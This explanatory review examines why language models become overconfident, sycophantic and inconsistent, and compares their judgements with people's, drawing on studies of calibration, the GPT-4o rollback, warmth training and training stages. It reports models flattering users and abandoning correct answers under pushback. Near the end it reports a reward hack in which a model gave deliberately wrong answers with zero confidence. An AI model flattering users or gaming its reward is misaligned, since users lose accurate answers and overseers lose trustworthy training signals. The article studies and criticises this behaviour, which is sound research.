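Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, and states 95% confidence in 98% of its replies and 40% confidence in the other 2%. The average penalty is 0.54 for the 95% replies and 0.24 for the 40% replies, which gives 0.536 across all replies. The adjustment towards 40% is then 0.02 × (0.536 − 0.24), or about 0.006. If the model used both figures equally often, the average across all replies would be 0.391 and the adjustment would be 0.5 × (0.391 − 0.24), or about 0.076, which is nearly 13 times as strong.

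An experiment also supports this explanation. When the team first trained models to use a wide range of confidence figures, calibration improved under all five reinforcement learning methods it tried. This is good evidence that the initial habit keeps confidence high during later training, but it doesn't show where the habit comes from. It may arise because people reward a confident tone, as Michael and colleagues suggest.

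Post-training can also make token probabilities overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

Rewarding a model only for whether its answer is right could have this effect. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these match their true chances of being right. If it samples in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A's chance of being right is still 60%. The GPT-4 charts compare whole stages of training, so they can't show whether this was the cause.

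### Training on human preferences

Training on human preferences can reward agreement if people favour answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for this. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to a bias towards agreement in the model that predicts which answers people will prefer, which training then amplified in the assistant. They started from models already trained as assistants, so their results don't show how much of the behaviour came from earlier stages.

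Two years later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it had made the model too sycophantic. The company's longer account, which the blogger lennxa quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

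An invented example shows how training can favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and feedback 20%, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.74. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.78 to 0.70.

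OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style. Some of them found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users liked it in a trial against the old version. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness. A trial based on what users like may have the same weakness as training on their preferences. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, too, people preferred the model that approved of what they had done.

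OpenAI could examine its own training data and rewards, so its explanation deserves some weight. But because it made several changes at once, the episode can't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

### Training a model to sound warm

An experiment in *Nature* isolates one change in training much better. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small and Qwen-2.5-32B) to sound friendlier and then measured their errors.

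The team took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply with more empathy, more informal language and more validation of the user, while keeping its meaning and factual content the same. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested every model before and after on medical exam questions, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and general knowledge.

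All five models made more errors after the training. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The overall estimate is 7.43 points. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. Error rates ranged from 4% to 35% before the training, and the average relative increase was 60%.

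The gap between the warm models and the originals also depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors made by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| The user expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| The user expresses admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference compared with the plain question.

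In a separate analysis, the team added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. On plain questions it was 6.8 points higher. About four of the 11 points therefore came from agreeing more readily with the user's mistake, and the rest from a general loss of accuracy.

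Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between three points higher and 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

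The warm models did about as well as before on MMLU and school mathematics problems, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. So the models did not simply become less capable, and a developer who ran only standard tests like these could miss the problem.

The comparison with the cold versions is strong evidence that the warm style, or something closely tied to it, caused the errors. However, GPT-4o may have made some replies vaguer or less accurate while rewriting them, and the team compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Companies also use more elaborate training than the team did, so the size of the effect may differ in newer assistants.

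The models in this experiment learned from example replies, without ratings or thumbs-up feedback. Models can therefore become more sycophantic without training on human preferences.

### Where deference first appears

Researchers can search for the origin more directly in open models, because some developers publish a version from each stage of training. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions from five families of small models, mostly from 2024: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from Llama 3.1), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Some families included versions from two stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the answer that people or other models preferred.

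Yao and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". How often the answer changes depends both on how firmly the model held its answer and on how strongly the line affects it, so they also measured these two separately, as the lead and the push. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer, before the suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The suggested answer can replace the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

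| Invented model | Own answer | Suggested answer | Lead | Push | Lead afterwards | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | Yes |
| After post-training | 98% | 0.5% | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | No |

The suggestion has twice as much influence on the second model, but a test that counted changed answers would call that model more resistant.

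The real models resembled this example. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four sets of questions changed by only a few points. The post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often in response to a suggestion in the question, although the push was no weaker. Larger leads also make a model harder to correct when its answer is wrong.

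Even models with no post-training gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each model family on four sets of questions, and the pretrained and released versions agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences more than their direction. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it widened the gap in influence between a professor's claim and a mere mention of an option, but in Llama 3.1 it left the gap about the same. Pretraining could plausibly teach a model to trust professors, since people do so in much of what they write.

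Not all of the influence came from trust. The line "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that unsigned lines were enough to change many answers.

The results were very different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues used the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no other option. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five groups by size of lead.

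The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. They gave up almost none of their most certain answers and at most 20% in every other group, except for Qwen2.5's two least certain groups. The released assistants gave up more than half of their least certain answers, and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of them. The assistants gave up 6% to 52% of even their most certain answers.

The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and preference optimisation reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. Example answers in which an assistant apologises and revises its reply might teach a model to give in, but the study did not test which part of the training caused the behaviour.

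The assistants changed their answers more often when the user named a different option. When the original question included "I think the answer is B", they switched on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. OLMo-2 changed every answer in its most certain group, Mistral and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of theirs, and Qwen2.5 changed about a quarter. If a model changes its answers equally often regardless of how certain it was, it is probably complying with the user rather than weighing the objection as evidence.

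Comparing the same model before and after post-training is close to an experiment, and it supports the view that post-training makes models give in more often in conversation. But pretrained models have not learned to take part in a conversation, so some may have kept their answers because they did not treat the second message as an objection. OLMo-2's pretrained version stopped giving usable answers after that message, so the team excluded it. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

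Other studies, including two from 2026 cited by Yao and colleagues, reach different conclusions. In Genadi and colleagues' study, small pretrained models abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. In Blank and colleagues' study, capitulation grew mainly during preference training. How much each training stage contributes may well depend on the model and on how researchers set up conversations with pretrained models.

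### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that respond to a user's opinion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three small assistants from 2024. These models process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

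The team chose factual questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. In one example, the right answer is D, helium, but the user believes it is B, hydrogen, and the model answers B. The team ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied the model's internal activity at one point from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this restores the right answer, the activity at that point helped to produce the mistake. A score of 0 means the copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference.

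The team needed a control because a part of the model that only chooses the final letter would also score highly. The control omits the user's opinion and swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen. The model again answers B, this time correctly. Any part that matters only when the user has stated an opinion is probably carrying that opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the end of the prompt around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17 onwards. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

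Mostly the same heads were involved when the opinion took other forms. The team compared the ten most influential early heads for the original questions with the top ten in three variations: the questions had no lettered options, the user named a wrong answer after the model had replied, or the user described an answer without using its words ("the lightest and most abundant element"). Eight of the ten matched in each variation. The heads therefore seem to respond to what the user believes, not just to a repeated word or letter.

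When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the top ten heads matched those for a stated opinion. Several of the others carried information about the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they help to suppress it. These heads did not help cause the switch when the user rejected the answer and also named another one. A user's doubt may therefore work by weakening the original answer rather than by promoting a new one, as a stated opinion does.

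That difference could help explain why, in Huang and Zhang's tests of newer models, how much a model shifted in response to an opinion barely predicted how much it would shift in response to a bare challenge.

Switching the heads off shows that they help cause sycophantic agreement in these models, but not how training produced them. The team also selected questions where the opinion had already changed the answer, and did not test larger models or long conversations.

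### System prompts, memory and long conversations

A model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives before the user's question. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places at the start of a conversation, usually hidden from the user. Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt containing the same instructions for warmth they had used to create the training replies. This could also reduce accuracy, though the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a wrong belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. Only the instructions had changed, so a system prompt can cause such errors without retraining.

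Developers can also use training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy. After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it stated in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would refine both for this purpose.

Many assistants also store information about a user and add it to later conversations. If the employer has often told a model that he values experience over qualifications, the stored note could affect its grade for the next applicant, even if he doesn't mention the preference again. The evidence for this is thin. *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a news article about the GPT-4o update, reports that memory may make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no definitive evidence. The Decoder stated more firmly that the memory feature had increased sycophancy. A controlled test would compare a model's answers to the same question when it has an accurate profile of the user, a profile with the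 opposite views, and no profile.

Long conversations give a user more chances to get a model to change its answer, as Tang and colleagues found when their simulated user kept objecting for 25 turns. Yao and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Hong and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, in which repeated objections also overturned more answers than a single objection.

Several of the causes above could combine in a long conversation. Each new message from the user can repeat the wrong answer, and in small models even a neutral mention of an option makes the model more likely to choose it. The model's earlier replies also stay in the conversation, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 12B tended to stick to an answer it could see it had given. This tendency would help a model keep defending the right answer, but once the model has agreed with the user, it could make the model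 repeat the wrong answer even if the user stops objecting.

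## How do models compare with people?

The employer may care less whether a model grades perfectly than whether it grades better than his colleagues. Researchers have given people and models many of the same tasks, but the design of a comparison can easily favour one side.

### What makes a comparison fair

Repeated runs of one model correspond to one person judging the same case several times, not to several people judging it once. Suppose three colleagues grade an application 5, 7 and 9, and each would give it the same grade again next month. A model that grades it 6, 7 and 8 on three runs is less consistent than any of the colleagues, even though its grades are closer together. Some researchers assign each run a persona with a different age, sex and occupation, but all the answers still come from the same model.

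A model may also have read about a famous experiment and its results during training, whereas most volunteers have not seen it before. Familiarity with the original puzzle could explain much of why Shao's reasoning agents did so much worse on the well-known Wason card puzzle when ordinary words replaced the letters and numbers, although the new version may be harder for people too. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing new questions.

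People and models should also get the same instructions, incentives and tools. In Chen and colleagues' test of whether replies on a Reddit forum change people's minds, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite said "yes" to about 80% of the replies when it answered as the person who wrote the post, but to only about 20% when it predicted that person's reaction as an observer. A researcher could therefore find the model much easier or much harder to persuade than people, depending on the prompt.

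The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The human baseline in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' *Confidence Bench* is a single volunteer, who can't represent people in general. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) note that they compared average people with models that were good enough for companies to release, and suggest that human experts might be a fairer match.

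### How noisy are people?

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the noise audit, a way to measure how much professionals disagree. An organisation has several employees judge the same cases independently, then compares their judgements. It can do this without knowing the right answers.

In one audit at an insurance company, executives expected the prices two underwriters set for the same policy to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices. For example, one underwriter might set a price of $7,250 and another $12,750.

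The book separates three sources of noise. Some people are more lenient than others overall, which the authors call level noise. People also differ in what they care about, so one grader may favour experience and another qualifications. This is stable pattern noise. Finally, the same person may judge the same case differently on another day, which is occasion noise. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

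total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

Yagubyan found that a model's repeated grades for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. This run-to-run variability corresponds to occasion noise, so it should be compared with a human panel's occasion noise rather than its total noise. Suppose a panel's grades have a level noise of 1.0, a stable pattern noise of 1.2 and an occasion noise of 0.5, for a total of √(1 + 1.44 + 0.25), or about 1.6. The model's 0.6 is well below the panel's total but slightly above its occasion noise.

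An employer who replaces several graders with one model removes the first two kinds of noise, since the same model grades every applicant. But if that model undervalues experience, it does so for every applicant, and part of the noise becomes bias.

### Do models vary less than people?

Models' judgements often vary less than those of a group of people, but it is much less clear that they vary less than those of one person who judges the same case twice.

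*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compares GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people who had played an auction game in earlier experiments. In each of 60 rounds, the player offers an item to one, four, seven or ten bidders and sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, the lowest price at which the item can sell. If at least one bid reaches the reserve price, the highest bidder pays either that price or the second-highest bid, whichever is higher. Otherwise the player earns nothing. The researchers ran 40 copies of each model and gave each copy the age, gender and field of study of a real participant.

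People's reserve prices had a standard deviation of 23.25, compared with 7.60 to 11.68 for the models. However, these figures pool all players and rounds. If 20 people had always set a price of 4 and another 20 had always set 50, the standard deviation would have been 23 even though nobody changed their price.

A second measure, entropy, is calculated separately for each player and shows how widely that player's prices are spread. A player who uses two prices equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one who uses four equally often has 2 bits. About three quarters of the people were above 2 bits, while the models rarely exceeded 1.2. Individual people therefore varied their prices more than the models did. But the number of bidders changed between rounds and players saw their profits, so some of this variation came from people responding to new information or trying a new strategy.

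The team also ran each setup three times, and the models' prices and profits correlated above 0.99 between runs. Changing the temperature made little difference. People have no matching figure, because the same people would have to play the same 60 rounds again with no memory of the first time.

Steady prices were not necessarily good prices. In theory, the best reserve price r for this kind of auction satisfies

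r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r),

where F(r) is the chance that a bidder values the item at less than r, and f(r) is how fast that chance rises with r. The number of bidders doesn't appear in the formula. For the two distributions of bidders' valuations that the team describes, the best price works out at about 42 and 63. People set 27 on average and the models set 16 to 23, so the models were further from the best price. The models still earned slightly more per round (33.0 to 34.5, against 32.8), probably because people sometimes set very high prices and failed to sell. The team describes the models as converging on rational, profit-maximising behaviour, which fits their profits better than their prices.

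Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the study for businesses, adds that models often react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation. In the auctions, however, people reacted more strongly than the models to additional bidders. As the number of bidders rose from four to ten, people kept raising their prices to nearly 40, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26.

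The models also varied their prices more when the team showed them the first 30 rounds of a real person's game and told them to continue in the same way. The entropy of their prices roughly doubled but stayed below that of people's prices. Low variability is therefore partly a default that a prompt can change. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) compared people's choices in everyday scenarios with advice from 25 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 chose between two courses of action, one of which expressed a trait such as assertiveness. The models wrote advice in their own words, and another model identified which of the two actions it favoured.

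When people divided almost evenly, the models still gave mostly the same advice each time. The team calls this overconfidence, but it differs from stating too high a probability of being right. The team also compares ten people with one model. A person who favours speaking up may give that advice every time, even if half of the population disagrees, and we wouldn't call them overconfident for that reason alone. The result does matter to a company that uses a model to stand in for a population, because the model's answers would hide the disagreement among people.

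### Decisions that don't fit the judge's own ratings

A judge can also be inconsistent by making a decision that conflicts with their own assessment of the case. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) looked for this in disability assessments in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*. They gave fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge rated how well the person functioned, from 1 to 5, then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. In Poland, a decision that someone needs such care can give their family access to substantial benefits.

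The team found no significant relationship between judges' ratings of people's functioning and how often they granted care, either among the experts or among the models. One would expect worse ratings to go with more care, and the team concluded that both groups were inconsistent.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A small study can easily miss a real relationship, and three runs of each of seven models are not 21 independent judges. The team also appears to have related judges' ratings to how many times each judge granted care, which can hide consistent decisions. Suppose one judge rates three people 2, 3 and 4, another rates the same people 3, 4 and 5, and both grant care only to the first person, whom they rated lowest. Each judge's decisions match their ratings, but comparing the two judges would show no relationship, because the second gave higher ratings and granted care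 the same number of times. A better test would check whether each judge granted care to the people they rated lowest.

The judges also filled in a questionnaire about intellectual humility, with items on whether their beliefs might be mistaken. The models averaged 41.4 out of a possible 45 and the experts 29.0. Higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group. Taubenfeld and colleagues similarly found that models described themselves as not very impulsive but gave advice that leaned towards impulsiveness. A model's modest description of itself is therefore poor evidence of how carefully it judges.

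### Risky choices

Some inconsistencies depend on how a choice is presented. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people in the United States to choose between gambles. They took the gambles from classic experiments and changed them so that models could not rely on remembered answers.

One option might be a 70% chance of winning $100, and the other a certain $60. The gamble is worth $70 on average, so someone who only wants the highest average payoff takes it. If the amounts are losses, the same person should take the certain loss of $60. People often do the opposite, taking the certain gain but gambling to avoid the certain loss. The order in which the two options are presented should make no difference.

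The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an ideal payoff maximiser, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The order of the options had little effect on their choices. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations with the payoff maximiser below 0.5. The order of the options and the switch between gains and losses strongly affected their choices.

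Neither group closely resembled people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. People's correlation with the payoff maximiser was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues suggest this is because they had picked choices where people tend to depart from payoff maximisation.

By the team's measures, people were closer to reasoning models than to conversational ones in how little order and framing affected them. But the team ran each model ten times per question and treated the 360 people as a single distribution, which can hide changes in individual people's choices. If 30 people in a hundred switched from option A to option B when the order changed, and another 30 switched from B to A, the share choosing A would stay the same and people would look perfectly consistent. Pooling people can also make them look indecisive, since a 60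 to 40 split could come from people who each have a firm preference.

The difference between the two groups of models is easier to trust, because the team tested both in the same way. The team also compared related open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical version, and found that those trained in mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to the payoff maximiser. This is good evidence that a model's training affects how much it resembles people, although related models can differ in other ways too.

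### Are models more overconfident than people?

Both people and models tend to be overconfident, and neither is clearly better at judging its own accuracy. Cash and colleagues ran five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. Participants predicted the results of American football games and the winners of Oscars, guessed what quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions. One set concerned an unnamed university and used unpublished data, so neither people nor models could look up the answers.

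The models' estimated scores were closer than people's to the actual scores in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as close in four and further away in seven. These 24 comparisons overlap, so they are not independent. The models were better than people at telling right answers from wrong ones in ten of 28 comparisons, about as good in 14 and worse in four.

In the last three studies, participants estimated their total score before and after the main round. The table shows how far the average estimate was above or below the average score.

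| | Sketches (out of 20), before / after | General trivia (out of 22), before / after | University trivia (out of 30), before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.7 / +0.5 | −0.4 / −1.8 | +2.5 / +1.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4, then GPT-4o) | +0.7 / +3.6 | +3.3 / +3.4 | +6.4 / +6.6 |
| Gemini (1.5 Flash, then 2.0 Flash) | +9.1 / +13.5 | +4.9 / +6.7 | +1.1 / +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | – | −2.1 / −1.1 | −0.3 / +1.0 |
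| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | +1.6 / +0.5 | +3.9 / +3.4 |

(GPT-4 guessed the sketches, and GPT-4o answered both sets of trivia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered only the university trivia.)

Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst on the sketches. It predicted that it would get about ten of 20 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards raised its estimate to more than 14. ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates after every one of these tasks, even though their first estimates were already too high. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate both times and ended up closer to its actual score.

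Cash and colleagues conclude that most of the models did not learn from experience the way people do. People can notice that a question felt hard or that an answer came slowly, and the team suspects that models have no such signals. The results support the conclusion only in part. Nobody told the participants which of their answers in the main round were right, so the studies tested whether they could sense that they had done poorly rather than whether they could respond to a known bad result. People also lowered their estimates in all three tasks, including the general trivia, where their first estimate had been about right and where they finished expecting to do worse than chance. Some of their improvement in the other two tasks may therefore come from a general loss of confidence after a hard test.

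The conditions also differed somewhat. People had 15 seconds per sketch and earned a cent for each right answer, plus a small bonus for an accurate estimate. Repeated conversations with one chatbot are also similar to one another, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 people.

An older model differed much more from people. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, first released in 2023, on 60 questions about Japan and compared 87 runs of the model with 87 Japanese speakers. The questions came in three formats. For example, "What is the largest lake in Japan?" could be asked with no options, with four options, or as a yes/no question about Lake Biwa.

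| Format | People: accuracy | People: confidence | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four options | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| No options | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

GPT-4 was more accurate, but people were better calibrated. Without answer options, people's accuracy fell by about 21 points and their confidence by 14 to 16. GPT-4's accuracy fell by nine or ten points and its confidence by two to four. People had an advantage because they answered all three formats in sequence and could compare them, while GPT-4 answered each question separately.

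People's average confidence also varied far more from person to person (a standard deviation of about 15 points) than GPT-4's did from run to run (about 1 point). Because all 87 runs came from one model, this doesn't show that GPT-4 is unusually rigid.

Neither study included a model released in 2026. Calibration tests of newer models, such as the test of GPT-5.6 Sol on financial documents, did not include a group of people doing the same work.

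### Are models easier to influence?

Human conformity rates vary widely between countries, periods and studies, even on Asch's line task, so there is no single human rate to compare with a model's. Chen and colleagues instead compared models with people's reactions to real arguments.

Each pair of Reddit replies contained one that the original poster had publicly said changed their mind and one that had not changed it. Random guessing would match the real outcome half the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, matched it 58.9% of the time (κ = 0.178), and GPT-4o-mini was the worst (κ = 0.079).

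Some models were easier to persuade than people, and others were harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many replies that had failed to persuade the real person, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had succeeded. The models still agreed with one another considerably more than with people, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments.

Longer replies and replies with links tended to persuade both people and models. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while models were more likely to be persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on models. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of people and 24% of models, but this gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies, or 1% of the sample.

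The study had no comparison group of human readers, so low agreement with the original poster doesn't show that the models judged arguments worse than a person would. Each reply had to persuade one particular person, whose background the models didn't know, and another human reader might have predicted the outcome no better. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in a discussion, so a reply that helped to persuade them would look like a failure.

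Taubenfeld and colleagues found a different kind of deference in their everyday scenarios. The largest models almost always agreed with people when all ten had chosen the same action, but agreement levelled off in the low-to-mid 80 per cent range when fewer than nine in ten people agreed. The team read the cases where models went against a clear majority and found that, in social disputes, the models often favoured harmony over standing one's ground.

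In an invented example, someone asks what to do about a colleague who keeps taking credit for their work. Most people might recommend raising the matter, while a model suggests letting it go to keep the peace. Such advice tells the user to give way to someone else, but it doesn't show that the model itself gives way to the user. Advice meant only to please the user might well encourage them to fight. The team doesn't say how often the pattern occurred.

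Cheng and colleagues found that models approved of users' actions more often than people did, which is closer to sycophancy. But none of these studies compared how people and models respond to the same persistent objections to their own correct answers. That would be the most direct way to find out which give in more easily.

### When similar results have different causes

People and models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. In Cash and colleagues' sketching task, people and ChatGPT were most overconfident on largely the same drawings, with a correlation of 0.91. This need not mean that they share a process, because a drawing of a bear that looks like a dog could mislead any judge that recognises shapes, however it works. The similarity also seems to depend on the material, since in the general trivia study the correlations between people's overconfidence and that of the four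 models were only 0.01 to 0.11.

People and models both show the hard-easy effect, but regression to the mean could produce it in either, so finding it in a model is weak evidence that the model estimates its confidence the way people do.

Whether people and models seem to share an attitude to risk can also depend on which version of a formula researchers fit to their choices. Ge and colleagues described choices between gambles with prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. One of its numbers, σ, describes how the value of money grows with the amount. In the usual form, x dollars have a value of x^σ, so σ = 1 means that $100 is worth ten times as much as $10. With one version of the theory, people's σ was 0.87, well within the range of the leading models, and $100 was worth about 7.4 times as much to them as $10. With another version, which fitted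 the same choices about equally well, their σ was 0.04, far from the models, and $100 was worth only about 1.1 times as much as $10.

Models and people can also become more alike because people's behaviour changes. When Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, the choices of reasoning models became more similar to people's. The team attributes this mainly to the people, whose choices moved closer to the payoff maximiser's when they saw the list.

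In the disability study, the models granted care in an average of 3.6 cases out of ten, close to the physicians' 3.7 and below the psychologists' 5.4. Most of the models also defined "basic life needs" as most physicians did, as eating, washing, dressing and moving around, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Wodziński and colleagues suggest that the models learned a medical view of disability from their training, but the models and physicians could have reached similar totals by granting care to different people. A model's definition may not explain its decisions either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the ability to communicate as a basic need, but this broader definition did not lead it to grant care more often.

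## What makes models steadier, better calibrated and less deferential?

A remedy can also test a proposed cause. If models are overconfident because their training rewards only right answers, adding a reward for confidence that matches accuracy should reduce the overconfidence. The most useful experiments train copies of one model with and without that reward, then check whether accuracy falls and whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar questions.

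### Rewarding honest confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, on trivia questions. The model answers a question, then states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, which the software converts to a probability q. The reward is log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

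p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p and negative when q is above p, so the model scores best on average when it honestly states p. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.61 points on average if it states 70%, 0.69 if it states 50% and 0.93 if it states 95%.

The Brier score has the same property, but the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme confidence in wrong answers much more heavily. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The team limited the logarithmic penalty by treating confidence levels of 0% and 100% as slightly less extreme.

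The table shows the model before and after training. It trained only on the trivia questions.

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Medical exams | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved greatly on the medical questions but not on the common-sense ones. Confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones on both sets of questions. Accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 63.1% because the team fixed each answer before rewarding the confidence figure. Calibration error also fell in four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, though it stayed above 0.12 in the two Qwen2.5 models.

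### When a model gains by giving up

Developers usually want to train answers and confidence together, but a scoring rule alone can then reward wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Under the Brier rule, it loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 points on average if it honestly states 60% confidence, but nothing if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. Training it with only the Brier or the logarithmic rule reduced its accuracy to 0.03% or less on all four question sets. Models trained with rewards that allow this trick sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

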